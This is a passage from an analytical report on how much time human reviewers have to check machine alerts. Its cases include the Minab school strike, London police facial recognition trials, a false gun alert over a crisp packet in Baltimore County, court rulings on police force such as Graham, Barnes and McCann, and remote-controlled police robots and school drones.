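Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, reported on 11 March that within two weeks a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and the military had opened a formal investigation. The same day, The Washington Times (2026) quoted the New York Times as reporting that officials had not yet explained why nobody had double-checked the outdated information.

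A general from outside CENTCOM led the investigation and submitted a report in April, which CENTCOM then held. Cohen's sources said that leaders had never ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, and that only a handful of officers could see what the investigators had learned from interviews. Commanders still launching strikes could have used those lessons. However, a US official told CNN that the investigation replaced the usual review and took so long because the failures went back years.

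Officials involved in the unreleased inquiry told Bloomberg in September that investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. In October, according to Crust News, advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

There is therefore no public official finding that AI caused the strike. Some headlines suggest otherwise, such as *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), but that article lists AI as one of several causes. Former officials told the news site Semafor that people were to blame, because people had maintained the outdated data. That account is compatible with "overreliance on AI". None of these reports describes Maven misidentifying the school as a military building and selecting it as a target.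 The reported failure is that people trusted the software to detect an error in records that other people had neglected.

### How much time would have helped

Because the database entry was wrong, a reviewer could have caught the error only by checking another source, and several were easy to reach. The school had its own website and was active on social media, and the football pitch had been visible from space for years. A few minutes with a recent satellite image would probably have exposed the mistake. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The State Department said it didn't consider the mission's report credible.

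Those minutes were available, because the building could not move and, as the senators' letter points out, the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Commanders have a good reason to strike many sites at once on the first day, before the enemy can move people and equipment out of them. That is a reason to attack quickly once the list is ready, but it doesn't require them to leave doubtful entries on the list. Removing one target out of 1,000 until someone has rechecked it reduces the first day's attack by 0.1 per cent.

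Checking all the doubtful entries would have taken more time, but not a great deal. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 targets carried warnings about old data, and each needed half an hour of an analyst's time. Twenty analysts could finish those 100 hours of work in five hours. The real number of warnings could be much higher. If nearly every entry carried one, commanders would have learned to ignore them, and a rule blocking strikes on flagged targets would have halted the campaign. An organisation in that position needs to update its records before a campaign puts it under time pressure.

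CENTCOM had also cut its civilian harm team from ten full-time staff to one in 2025, according to a letter from senators published by Senator Luján's office (2026), although other reporting indicated that the military later added people to help with the war. Ten specialists working 12 hours each could have spent about seven minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while one could have spent 43 seconds. Cooper told the Senate that the other nine had moved to different roles and still worked on protecting civilians, as part of a change "from compliance to culture". Even if so, making everyone responsible for a check makes it harder to tell whether anyone did it for a particular building.

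Cooper also described Minab as "the one incident that we've had after more than 13,000 strikes". That count includes only what CENTCOM had chosen to investigate, so it doesn't establish an error rate of one in 13,000. The senators' April letter lists other allegations, including a missile attack on a school and sports hall in Lamerd that killed at least 21 people, and refers to reports of attacks on more than 20 schools by one or other of the attacking countries. The rate of mistaken strikes is unknown, and the military had fewer people to work it out because most of the civilian harm team was gone.

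### Whether approval is enough

The warning to Congress that Oliverio reported, that human approval may not be enough, came at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of House members, on 16 September 2026. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts, but none from the Pentagon or Palantir.

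The testimony is expert opinion and doesn't establish how long anyone in CENTCOM spent on a target, but the Minab strike supports it. According to every published account, people approved that strike without correcting a mistake that an analyst had spotted seven years earlier. Several senators have since proposed bills that would require human control of military AI, but Just Security notes that the bills don't specify how much time a reviewer needs.

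Ukrainian drone makers have a more practical reason for leaving the final decision to strike to a person. Ihor Matviyuk, head of the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. His drones strike only on an operator's command, "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the reporter said the same.

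These manufacturers are describing their own products, and a journalist's few interviews can't show what crews do in battle. Other companies may allow more automation and prefer not to discuss it. But Ukraine has strong reasons to speed up its attacks, so it is significant that these companies think the operator is worth the delay. An operator watching live video of one target also has a much easier job than an analyst with a list of 1,000, because the operator can see the evidence on the screen and has only one decision to make.

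Matviyuk wants drones to rely less and less on human operators, and he thinks automatic targeting already works in large offensives against targets that aren't camouflaged. He argues for human approval largely because of what the software can't yet recognise, so his argument will weaken as recognition improves.

The Minab strike complicates his view. A walled compound beside a known naval base is the kind of fixed, visible target he considers suitable for automation, and he thinks the missiles almost certainly flew to the coordinates they had been given, without having to recognise a target. An operator watching live video might have noticed a school in session, but the people who approved the coordinates would have seen the football pitch only if they had asked for a recent picture.

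## Records of police acting on machine alerts

The people who approved the Minab strike could not reconsider once the missiles landed, but police acting on a machine's alert usually have several chances to catch a mistake. Someone normally reviews the alert, officers find the person it points to, and that person can talk to them, show identification or empty their pockets. The evidence improves at each step, but officers often get the best evidence only after they have stopped somebody, sometimes at gunpoint.

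Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 bars police from making a decision that significantly affects someone by automated processing alone, unless another law allows it (Fussey and Murray, 2019, *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*). The Act sets no minimum time for human review, so it is unclear whether a three-second look is enough.

### Comparing two faces while one of them walks away

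Live facial recognition software creates an alert when the similarity score between a passing face and one on the watchlist reaches a preset threshold. Officers then examine the two images to decide what to do, according to the High Court's *R (Thompson and Carlo)* (2026). Under the Metropolitan Police's current policy, an "engagement officer" assesses whether the match is viable, as the law firm CMS explains in *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. The Home Office also separates the operator from the engagement officer in its immigration enforcement procedure.

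| Stage | Who can check | Evidence | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | A reviewer in a van or control room | A camera image and a watchlist image | A few seconds if officers stand by the camera, longer if they stand further away |
| Search | An officer on the street | The person's face, plus the two images if a handheld device is working | Until the person disappears into the crowd |
| Stop | The officer who made the stop | Name, documents, fingerprints | Minutes |

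The time a reviewer has to check an alert depends largely on where the police choose to stand. People walk at about 1.4 metres per second, so someone who triggers an alert will reach an officer seven metres away in five seconds and an officer 70 metres away in 50. Standing farther away gives the reviewer more time but also gives the person more chances to turn a corner before reaching the officer.

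Fussey and Murray saw this trade-off when they observed the last six of ten trials that the Metropolitan Police ran between 2016 and 2019. At Stratford, in east London, officers stood beneath the cameras or a few metres behind them, so matched people were walking past them within seconds of an alert, while the reviewers were still supposed to be comparing the images. In Soho, pre-Christmas crowds made people hard to find. The reviewers could describe one man only as blond and in his twenties, because his clothes were out of the picture. In Romford, on the coldest day of the winter, they sent colleagues to look for a woman in a black coat with a fur hood, a description that probably fitted many people.

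Across the six trials, the software produced 42 alerts that Fussey and Murray could analyse. Officers rejected 16 of these alerts and tried to stop the people flagged by the other 26. They lost four in the crowd and stopped 22. Identity checks showed that the software had identified eight of the 22 correctly and 14 incorrectly.

Human review improved on the software. Of the alerts, 19% led to a confirmed match, compared with 36% of the stops. Most of the improvement came after the first two trials, in which officers accepted all five usable alerts, and all five were wrong. Nobody rejected an alert until midway through the third trial. Some early briefings probably discouraged rejections, since one officer told colleagues that the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". In the last four trials, officers rejected 16 of 37 alerts, and eight of their 17 stops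 were correct. Watchlists, locations and equipment also changed between trials, so experience may explain only part of the improvement.

### Stopping people before the review ends

The reviewers were supposed to decide before anyone approached the person, but they sometimes radioed a description to officers on the street while still comparing the images. This gave them more time to think and their colleagues a better chance of keeping the person in sight. However, officers tried to stop the person every time, even when the reviewers later decided that the match was wrong. A message meaning "keep an eye on her while we check" would have preserved the benefit. Fussey and Murray recommend that messages make clear whether officers should watch or intervene.

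Faulty equipment shortened the review further. During one Soho trial, the radios and tablets failed, so an officer who received an alert in the van hurried on foot after the man it had flagged. The match was wrong, and a later review found important differences between the two images. This is the trials' clearest case of an error that a slower look at the same evidence would probably have caught.

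The next day, two officers were looking at the same alert when one left the van to stop the person. The other kept thinking and decided that it was probably not a match, because the two faces seemed to differ in age. An identity check confirmed the match. Fussey and Murray point out, however, that acting this quickly on every alert that day would have gone badly, since officers rejected six of the other eight and lost the remaining two people in the crowd.

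In Romford, officers on the street had handheld devices that received alerts at the same time as the control room. The police intended them partly as a second check, but the devices also displayed matches below the control room's threshold, so officers on the street saw more doubtful candidates. They never rejected a control-room decision to stop someone, but they frequently overrode decisions not to. In the second Romford trial, they made the decisive choice to stop someone at least five times. Two of those people were on the watchlist, including one the control room had rejected.

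One of the three wrong stops involved a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plain-clothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street. They did not wait for the control room, which later judged the alert not credible.

Adding a reviewer helps only if that reviewer can prevent a stop. Suppose two officers each catch half of the wrong alerts, independently of each other. If both must approve a stop, a quarter of the wrong alerts will lead to one. If either can start a stop alone, three-quarters will, compared with half for a single reviewer. The Romford devices let one officer start a stop alone. Officers in the van also agreed to intervene whenever they disagreed about a match, so one officer's approval was enough there too.

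Alerts also came in bursts, so an average number of minutes per alert would describe some days poorly. In the second Romford trial, three alerts arrived within five minutes, and the control room couldn't deal with the second because it was still handling the first. At Stratford, one ten-hour deployment produced a single alert, which the reviewers accepted but which turned out to be wrong.

### Buying time with a higher threshold

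The police could have given reviewers more time by raising the similarity score needed to trigger an alert. In the four trials for which Fussey and Murray list these scores, the software used a threshold of 0.55 and raised 37 usable alerts. Seven scored 0.61 or more, and identity checks confirmed six of them. Checks confirmed only two of the 30 alerts that scored lower. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine wrong stops in those trials, but it would also have missed two confirmed matches.

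Going by these figures, much of the pressure on reviewers seems to have come from alerts that the software rated as weak, and filtering those out would take no staff time. But a good threshold is easy to pick after seeing the results, and some of the people whom officers lost in the crowd may have been on the list. With so few alerts, the same setting might also do worse elsewhere.

More time would not have corrected an outdated watchlist or the old database entry for the school in Minab. At Romford, the software correctly recognised a man whose case the courts had already dealt with. Police stopped him and found he was no longer wanted, but about an hour later he walked past the cameras and triggered another alert.

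### The Metropolitan Police since 2024

The force now reports far fewer mistakes. Between September 2024 and September 2025, its cameras scanned more than three million faces and raised ten false alerts, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers didn't stop four of the ten people, and they spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes. The deployments led to 962 arrests. The following April, the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* put the number of false alerts "last year" at 12, apparently for a slightly different period.

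Six wrong stops in a year is a great improvement on 14 in six trials. Better software probably explains much of the improvement, since the force counts false alerts before any officer intervenes. The figures are much weaker evidence of how well officers reviewed the alerts. If officers rejected the four false alerts that led to no stop, they caught 40% of the errors. But the force doesn't say whether they rejected those alerts or failed to find the people, and ten cases are too few for a reliable rate.

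Reviewers may also find the remaining errors harder to catch. In 2018, they could reject some alerts at a glance because the software had matched a man with a woman. Once software stops making such mistakes, the false matches left for reviewers are between people who look alike.

The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) reported that eight of the ten people in the false alerts were black. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on the ethnic make-up of the crowds that passed the cameras. If half of the people were black, chance alone would produce eight or more black people out of ten about 5% of the time. If 30% were black, this would happen about once in 600 times. Ten cases are too few to be conclusive, but they are a good reason to publish the crowds' ethnic make-up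 alongside the errors.

A correct alert doesn't always justify an arrest. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, told the BBC that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The watchlist also includes people living under court-imposed conditions, such as registered sex offenders whose internet use is restricted. Officers who find one of them have to check whether he has broken the conditions, for instance by looking at his phone. This takes minutes, and the software doesn't force them to hurry.

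The latest figures come from Croydon, in south London, where the force mounted cameras on lampposts and other street furniture instead of a van. Over 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026, more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* (2026). There was one false alert. Officers briefly stopped that person before realising the mistake, which the reviewer had also missed.

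Staff monitored the Croydon cameras remotely. Remote reviewers can't leave a van to chase someone, which removes one cause of hasty stops in the earlier trials. But they depend entirely on working communications, which failed repeatedly in 2018. The force planned to install similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Its officers struggled to find people in the Soho crowd in 2018, so they may again feel pressure to act before the review is over.

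Fussey and Murray record that in December 2018, a wrong match in Soho led officers to stop someone and check their fingerprints. The check revealed that the person was wanted for offences that didn't qualify for the watchlist, and the officers arrested them. The force also states that nobody has ever been arrested as a result of a false alert. It can fairly say that the reason for this arrest was those offences, but without the false alert, officers would have had no reason to stop the person.

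### What a false-alert rate means when targets are rare

British Transport Police, who police the railways, tried live facial recognition in London. They scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, and the trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, as Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

The two systems had almost the same rate of false alerts, one in about 470,000 faces in Croydon and one in more than 500,000 on the railway. They differed in how many wanted people walked past and were arrested. An officer in Croydon could therefore reasonably expect an alert to be right, while a railway officer had good reason to expect a mistake, even though the alert might have looked the same on both screens.

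The general formula is:

share of alerts that are correct = correct alerts ÷ (correct alerts + false alerts)

The number of correct alerts depends on how many people on the watchlist pass the camera, while the number of false alerts depends mainly on how many other people do. False matches are also less frequent with a shorter watchlist, because it has fewer faces for a passer-by to resemble. In an evaluation of the software that Essex Police used, the false-match rate was one in 5,700 with 18,000 images on the watchlist and one in 57,000 with 1,800 images, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial*.

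The table applies both rates to a crowd of 100,000. It assumes that the software recognises 90% of the listed people who walk past, which is within the range found in the Essex evaluation. The numbers of listed people are invented.

| Listed people in the crowd | Alerts that are correct, at one false match in 57,000 | Alerts that are correct, at one in 5,700 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 84% |
| 10 | 84% | 34% |
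| 1 | 34% | 5% |

If a police force announces a false-alert rate of a tiny fraction of 1%, its system's alerts may still be nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Officers need to know what share of recent alerts at similar locations were correct.

Longer lists also leave reviewers less time for each alert. Suppose a force expands its list from 1,800 images to 18,000, and the people added are as likely to walk past as those already listed. The number of listed people in the crowd rises from ten to 100. The share of correct alerts stays at 84%, but the number of alerts rises from about 11 to about 108, so the same reviewers have about a tenth of the time for each. If the people added live elsewhere and never walk past, the reviewers will get more alerts and a smaller share will be correct.

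Essex Police paused its deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. The force had run 77 deployments by then. The evaluation found no statistically significant differences between ethnic groups or sexes, although the software recognised 94% of listed black men and 86% of listed white men at one setting. Pausing is the simplest way to relieve pressure on reviewers, and Essex could do so because it could find most of the people it was looking for by other means or on another day.

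### The Thompson case

On 23 February 2024, live facial recognition software near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, with a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson, asked him to prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026). Big Brother Watch, which brought a legal challenge with him, says in *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition* that officers held him for almost 30 minutes even though he showed them several identity documents.

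Brothers often look alike, so a few more seconds with the two images might not have helped the reviewer. The documents were much better evidence. If Big Brother Watch's account is right, the officers had these documents and half an hour to correct the mistake, but they gave the alert more weight. That would be a clear example of automation bias without time pressure.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the group's director, lost their case on 21 April 2026. They had argued that the force's policy breached the European Convention on Human Rights by giving officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The court found that the policy constrained those choices clearly enough. It allows deployments only at crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security, or on specific intelligence about someone the police are seeking. It also requires senior authorisation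 and an assessment of whether each deployment is proportionate.

The Metropolitan Police says the ruling confirms that its policy complies with human rights law and contains effective safeguards. The court did say this, but it considered only the policy that the force adopted in September 2024, seven months after officers stopped Thompson. The claimants didn't argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the police's equality duty, and the judges refused to admit expert reports on how well the technology works. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

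One such question is how carefully an officer must check a match. The safeguards that persuaded the court mostly operate before the cameras are switched on, when senior officers have time to think. They can keep a deployment away from the wrong street or a name off the watchlist, but they don't give the reviewer longer to compare two faces. In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, Carlo announced an appeal that would seek to reserve the cameras for the most serious cases. Winning on that point would affect reviewers only indirectly, by shortening the watchlist.

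### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a student, was chatting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Maryland after football practice. He finished a bag of Doritos and put the empty bag in his pocket. Soon afterwards, he told The Baltimore Banner, several police officers arrived, pointed guns at him and told him to get on the ground. They handcuffed him, searched him and found the bag.

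The school district uses Omnilert, software that searches images from more than 7,000 cameras for objects that look like guns. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen was holding it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*.

People had time to check the picture, and they judged it correctly. The timeline below comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

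| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert raises the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a member of the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

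The review took about two minutes. The principal contacted the police 11 minutes after the reviewers had cancelled the alert, and officers arrived six minutes later. A spokesperson for the district acknowledged that the principal hadn't known about the cancellation at first. The principal, the school's police officer or the precinct could have found out with a single phone call. A longer review would not have prevented this failure of communication.

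The district's system made this failure more likely by sending alerts and cancellations to administrators "for awareness". The principal therefore received an unchecked warning about a gun at her school but had no formal role in assessing it. Anyone who takes such a warning seriously will want to call the police. The message also became more alarming as it was passed on. Omnilert flags objects and doesn't assess people, but by 7:23 its cancelled alert had become what looked like a new report of a suspicious person with a weapon, and the officers were looking for that person.

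The officers who arrived had little time, because people could have died if Allen had been holding a gun and they had waited. Their body cameras later recorded them questioning the alert, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, and the police department has defended their response. But the best evidence was the camera image, which three people had already examined without time pressure. The officers had to rush their decision because colleagues had not passed on the reviewers' careful decision.

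In response, the district promised to remind staff during annual training what alerts mean, and told administrators to take concerns directly to senior safety officials. The police said they would remind school officers of after-hours procedures. These measures rely on people remembering the procedure when they believe that someone has a gun. The district could instead send administrators only the alerts that reviewers have confirmed, but principals would then learn of a real gun about two minutes later, which could matter a great deal in an attack. The district could also send each cancellation to the police dispatcher. Without delaying any alerts, this would let the dispatcher ask whether a report concerned the alert that reviewers had just dismissed.

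A few weeks later, police went to Parkville High School in the same county after an Omnilert alert. Staff moved students while officers searched the building and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. Under the district's procedure, police should come only after reviewers confirm an alert, so either the reviewers wrongly confirmed this one or someone bypassed them again.

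The reviewers face an extreme version of the railway problem, because guns in view of a school camera are very rare. If each of the 7,000 cameras raises one false alert every ten years, the district will get 700 a year, or about two a day. If real guns appear five times a year, there will be 140 false alerts for every real one. A reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every gun. Two minutes of careful review is therefore worth protecting, even though reviewers will cancel almost every alert.

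### Gunshots and number plates

Gunshot detection alerts can be hard to check, even afterwards. These systems use microphones to pick up loud bangs and estimate where they came from. Someone can listen to the recording before police go, but a firework may sound much like a shot, and replaying the recording may not help. Officers who reach the spot and find nothing can't be sure whether the alert was false or the shooter has left. The error rate is therefore hard to measure, and reviewers don't get the feedback they would need to improve.

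Even a correct gunshot alert gives officers only a location and doesn't identify the shooter. If officers find 20 people nearby, one of whom fired, and treat each of them as the suspect, they will be wrong about 19. Officers have good reason to arrive quickly, since somebody may be bleeding, and to act quickly if the shooting is still in progress. That urgency doesn't justify searching a passer-by before asking what he saw.

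Number-plate readers give officers the most opportunity to check an alert. A camera reads a plate, and software compares it with a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. The camera may misread a character, but an officer behind the car can usually read the plate directly, compare the make and colour with the record, and ask a dispatcher whether the entry is still current. The officer can do all this while following the car, so the time for checking lasts as long as the car stays in sight. A driver who speeds away or threatens someone can shorten that time.

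Checking is worth the time here too. Suppose a patrol car's camera reads 10,000 plates a day and mistakes one of them for a plate on the list, and a stolen car passes once a week. Officers will get seven false alerts for every correct one. If they spent ten seconds reading the plate after each alert, it would take them a little over a minute a week and remove nearly all the errors. Reading the plate would not help the owner of a stolen car that police recovered last month if nobody has updated the list. Like the man in Romford who was no longer wanted, that driver depends on officers calling to check the record. If they don't call, they may point guns at the person who reported the theft.

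## Court rulings on split-second force, and armed police robots

If an officer shoots someone because of a false alert, a court may have to decide whether the officer acted lawfully. American and European judges both make allowances for people who have only seconds to decide, but they differ in how they treat the events that led to the time pressure. None of the leading rulings involved software that recognises weapons or faces, so applying them to such software requires some inference.

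### Graham v. Connor and the officer's point of view

American courts judge police force by a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a queue, hurried out and asked to go to another friend's house instead. A police officer named Connor found this suspicious, followed the car and stopped it while he checked what had happened in the shop. Nothing had happened there, but police used force on Graham during the stop, and he sued.

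The lower courts had required Graham to prove that officers acted maliciously and sadistically. The U.S. Supreme Court replaced this with "objective reasonableness", which depends on how a reasonable officer at the scene would have seen the situation. Judges consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether he was resisting arrest or fleeing. They must also allow for the "split-second judgments" that officers often have to make in "tense, uncertain, and rapidly evolving" circumstances, according to the ruling as quoted by Police Magazine.

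Courts judge an officer on the facts the officer reasonably knew at the time, so judges may not use hindsight for or against the officer. According to FLETC's *The “No 20/20 Hindsight” Rule*, a US government training text, it could be wrong to judge Connor by the later discovery that nothing had happened in the shop. But if he had learned the next day that Graham had a violent criminal record, that wouldn't have counted in Connor's favour either.

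A machine's alert would probably count among those facts. If a dispatcher passes on an alert about a man with a gun, the officer can argue that anyone in the same position would have expected a gun, even if the software had mistaken a crisp packet for one. The more certain the message sounds, the stronger this defence is. A police department that never tells officers how often its alerts are wrong might make their shootings easier to defend. This is an inference, and a judge could answer that a reasonable officer knows such software makes mistakes.

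### Barnes v. Felix and the last two seconds

On 28 April 2016, Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway outside Houston, received a radio alert about a car with unpaid tolls. He stopped the driver, Ashtian Barnes, and questioned him for less than two minutes before telling him to get out. Barnes opened the door but restarted the engine. As the car began to move, Felix jumped onto its doorsill, and two seconds later he fired the first of two shots into the car. He couldn't see inside because his head was above the roof. Barnes stopped the car about five seconds after it had started moving, but died at the scene.

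Barnes's mother sued. The lower courts followed a local precedent, the moment-of-threat rule, which let them consider only the two seconds when Felix was clinging to a moving car. They ruled for Felix because he could reasonably have feared for his life in those two seconds. Judge Higginbotham, who wrote the appeal court's opinion, also wrote a separate opinion criticising the rule he had applied. He would have found the shooting unreasonable if he could have considered the whole encounter.

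In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the moment-of-threat rule, holding that the inquiry into police force "has no time limit". The final moment will often matter most, but earlier events can make a person's behaviour look more or less threatening.

Considering what happened before a shooting can also help the officer. In an earlier case, Plumhoff v. Rickard, police shot a driver whose car had almost stopped. The officers had good reason to expect him to endanger people again, because he had just spent five minutes fleeing from police, sometimes at more than 100 mph, and was still trying to get away. A judge who considered only the moment of the shooting might have thought the danger was over.

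The U.S. Supreme Court sent the Barnes case back to the lower courts without deciding whether an officer's own "creation of a dangerous situation", such as Felix's jump onto the doorsill, counts against him. Felix argued that an officer who makes a mistake doesn't lose the right to defend himself. The argument is serious because an officer who has parked in a bad place may still face a gun. However, if earlier mistakes never counted, officers would have less reason to avoid putting themselves in situations where they have to shoot.

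Justice Kavanaugh, joined by three colleagues, wrote separately that an officer has few good options when a driver pulls away. Letting the driver go, chasing him, shooting at the tyres and grabbing the car are all dangerous, and the officer has a few seconds to choose. Kavanaugh discussed letting the car leave and tracing its number plate, which would have given the police much more time. He objected that they might never find the driver, who could hurt someone in the meantime, and that a person who flees over unpaid tolls may be hiding something worse. Even so, an officer who knows only about the tolls has less reason to hurry than one who is looking for a kidnapper.

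### McCann v. United Kingdom and the duty to plan

In McCann v. United Kingdom (1995), the European Court of Human Rights had already looked well beyond the final seconds before a shooting. In March 1988, soldiers from the SAS, a British special forces unit, shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar. Their superiors had told them that the three had planted a car bomb and could set it off by pressing a button. The soldiers said they fired when the suspects moved as if to detonate it. The three were carrying no weapons or detonator, and there was no bomb in the car, although they were planning an attack and had explosives in Spain.

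The judges accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot, so their actions did not in themselves violate the right to life. But the court found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated that right by the way the authorities ran the operation. Authorities must plan and control such operations so that lethal force is as unlikely as possible. These authorities had let the suspects into Gibraltar when they could have arrested them at the border, and had not allowed enough for the chance that their intelligence was wrong. The majority also criticised the soldiers' training to keep shooting until a suspect was dead.

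After only a quick look at the outside of the car, a soldier who was not an expert in explosives or radio thought the aerial looked out of place and reported a suspected bomb. By the time the report was passed on to the soldiers who fired, they were told there was definitely a bomb. The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County also became more alarming as people passed it on.

The supposed button also left the soldiers less time to decide. One soldier testified that the team had discussed beforehand how this made them more likely to have to shoot to kill. The judges thought "button job" oversimplified how such detonators work. If the briefing had said that there might be a bomb, and that the suspects might first have to set up a transmitter, a hand moving towards a pocket would have been a weaker reason to fire.

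The nine dissenting judges thought the majority was relying on hindsight. They argued that police might have had too little evidence to hold the suspects at the border, and that releasing them would have left them free to try again. The dissenters also assessed the planning but judged it adequate, so the close vote casts little doubt on the duty to plan. The court refused to award damages because the three suspects had been planning a bombing, and ordered the government to pay only legal costs.

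### Who made the time short

In both Gibraltar and Houston, someone's earlier choice helped create the emergency. Felix climbed onto a moving car, and the SAS soldiers' superiors told them it was certain that the suspects could set off a bomb by pressing a button. American judges can now take earlier events into account, but the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether judges may blame an officer for creating the danger. The European court can hold a state responsible even if the person who fired did nothing wrong.

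This difference matters for machine alerts because the organisation usually makes the choices that leave an officer short of time. It sets the alert threshold, hires the reviewers and decides what dispatchers pass on.

Suppose software monitoring a bus station mistakes a man's umbrella for a rifle. A reviewer with a long queue looks at the image for three seconds and confirms that it shows a rifle. The dispatcher reports "a man with a rifle" and doesn't mention the software. An officer drives there in four minutes, stops five metres from the man, gets out and shouts. The man turns round with the umbrella in his hand, and the officer shoots him two seconds later.

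| Question | United States | European Convention on Human Rights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the shooting unlawful simply because there was no rifle? | No | No | Settled |
| Can judges look further back than the last two seconds? | Yes | Yes | Settled |
| Does the alert help to justify the officer's belief? | Probably, as the officer had no reason to doubt it | Probably, for the same reason | Inference |
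| Does stopping five metres away count against the police? | The Supreme Court left open whether creating the danger counts | Probably, as part of how they ran the operation | Open in the US; inference in Europe |
| Does the three-second review count against anyone? | Probably not against the officer, who didn't know about it | Probably against the state | Inference |

The officer's final decision took less than 1% of the time between the alert and the shot. A second person could have looked at the image during the four-minute drive without delaying anyone.

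If the dispatcher had added that the report came from software and that 19 of its last 20 alerts were false, a reasonable officer would probably have stopped further away, behind cover, and watched the man for a moment. An officer who still rushed in and fired would have a weaker defence. An officer who had been warned could still move fast if there were shots or people running away. This would be the reply if police objected that a cautious approach could lead to deaths when an alert is real.

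### Three uses of remote-controlled machines

Courts make allowances for quick decisions partly because an officer who waits may die. Police can remove that danger by sending a machine and keeping the officer at a distance. In theory, the operator then has time to look again, give a warning or negotiate.

In July 2016, Dallas police used a robot to kill Micah Johnson, who had shot and killed five officers and barricaded himself in a building. Negotiators talked to him for hours until he started firing again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dallas police used a robot to kill a gunman* (2016). Officers then sent in a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot and detonated an explosive charge next to him. The charge weighed about a pound, according to 6abc's *Using Robot to Kill Cop-Shooting Suspect Was 'Last Resort,' Dallas PD Says* (2016). Experts told The Texas Tribune (2016) that US police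 had never killed anyone with a robot before.

People controlled the robot and decided to detonate the charge. The police chief said other options would have put his officers in grave danger. The police had longer to think than Felix did, but most of that time was during the negotiations, before they used the robot. The robot gave them a way to end the standoff without sending anyone in. It is hard to tell from the police account whether they could have kept waiting behind cover.

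In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, approved a policy that would have let police use robots in a similar way. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) said that trained officers would control the robots remotely and could use explosives only to save innocent lives, with authorisation from one of three senior officers. The department had no plans to fit guns to its robots. A week later, after public criticism, the supervisors voted to ban deadly force by robots for the time being and sent the issue back to a committee, according to the Associated Press's *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022). Police could still send robots into dangerous places ahead of officers.

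The requirement for senior approval would have suited a standoff like the one in Dallas, where police have hours to find the right person and explain the situation. In a shooting that lasts two minutes, police would either get approval too late to use the robot or get only a quick yes over the radio.

The newest machines are drones meant to stop school shootings. At least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado were due to get drones that can confront an attacker with sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, or ram him at 60 mph, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026). The first was Deltona High School in Florida, where remote pilots can deploy the drones, Roebuck reported in October in *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026). The operator, Campus Guardian Angel of Austin, Texas, had planned to install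 39 drones there, according to Blad's *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (2026). As of July, nobody had used the system in a real shooting.

A staff member raises the alarm with a panic button or an app, and professional pilots in Austin fly the drones using onboard cameras and maps of the school. The drones are therefore controlled by people too, and none of the machines described here is an autonomous weapon system.

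### How much time the school pilots have

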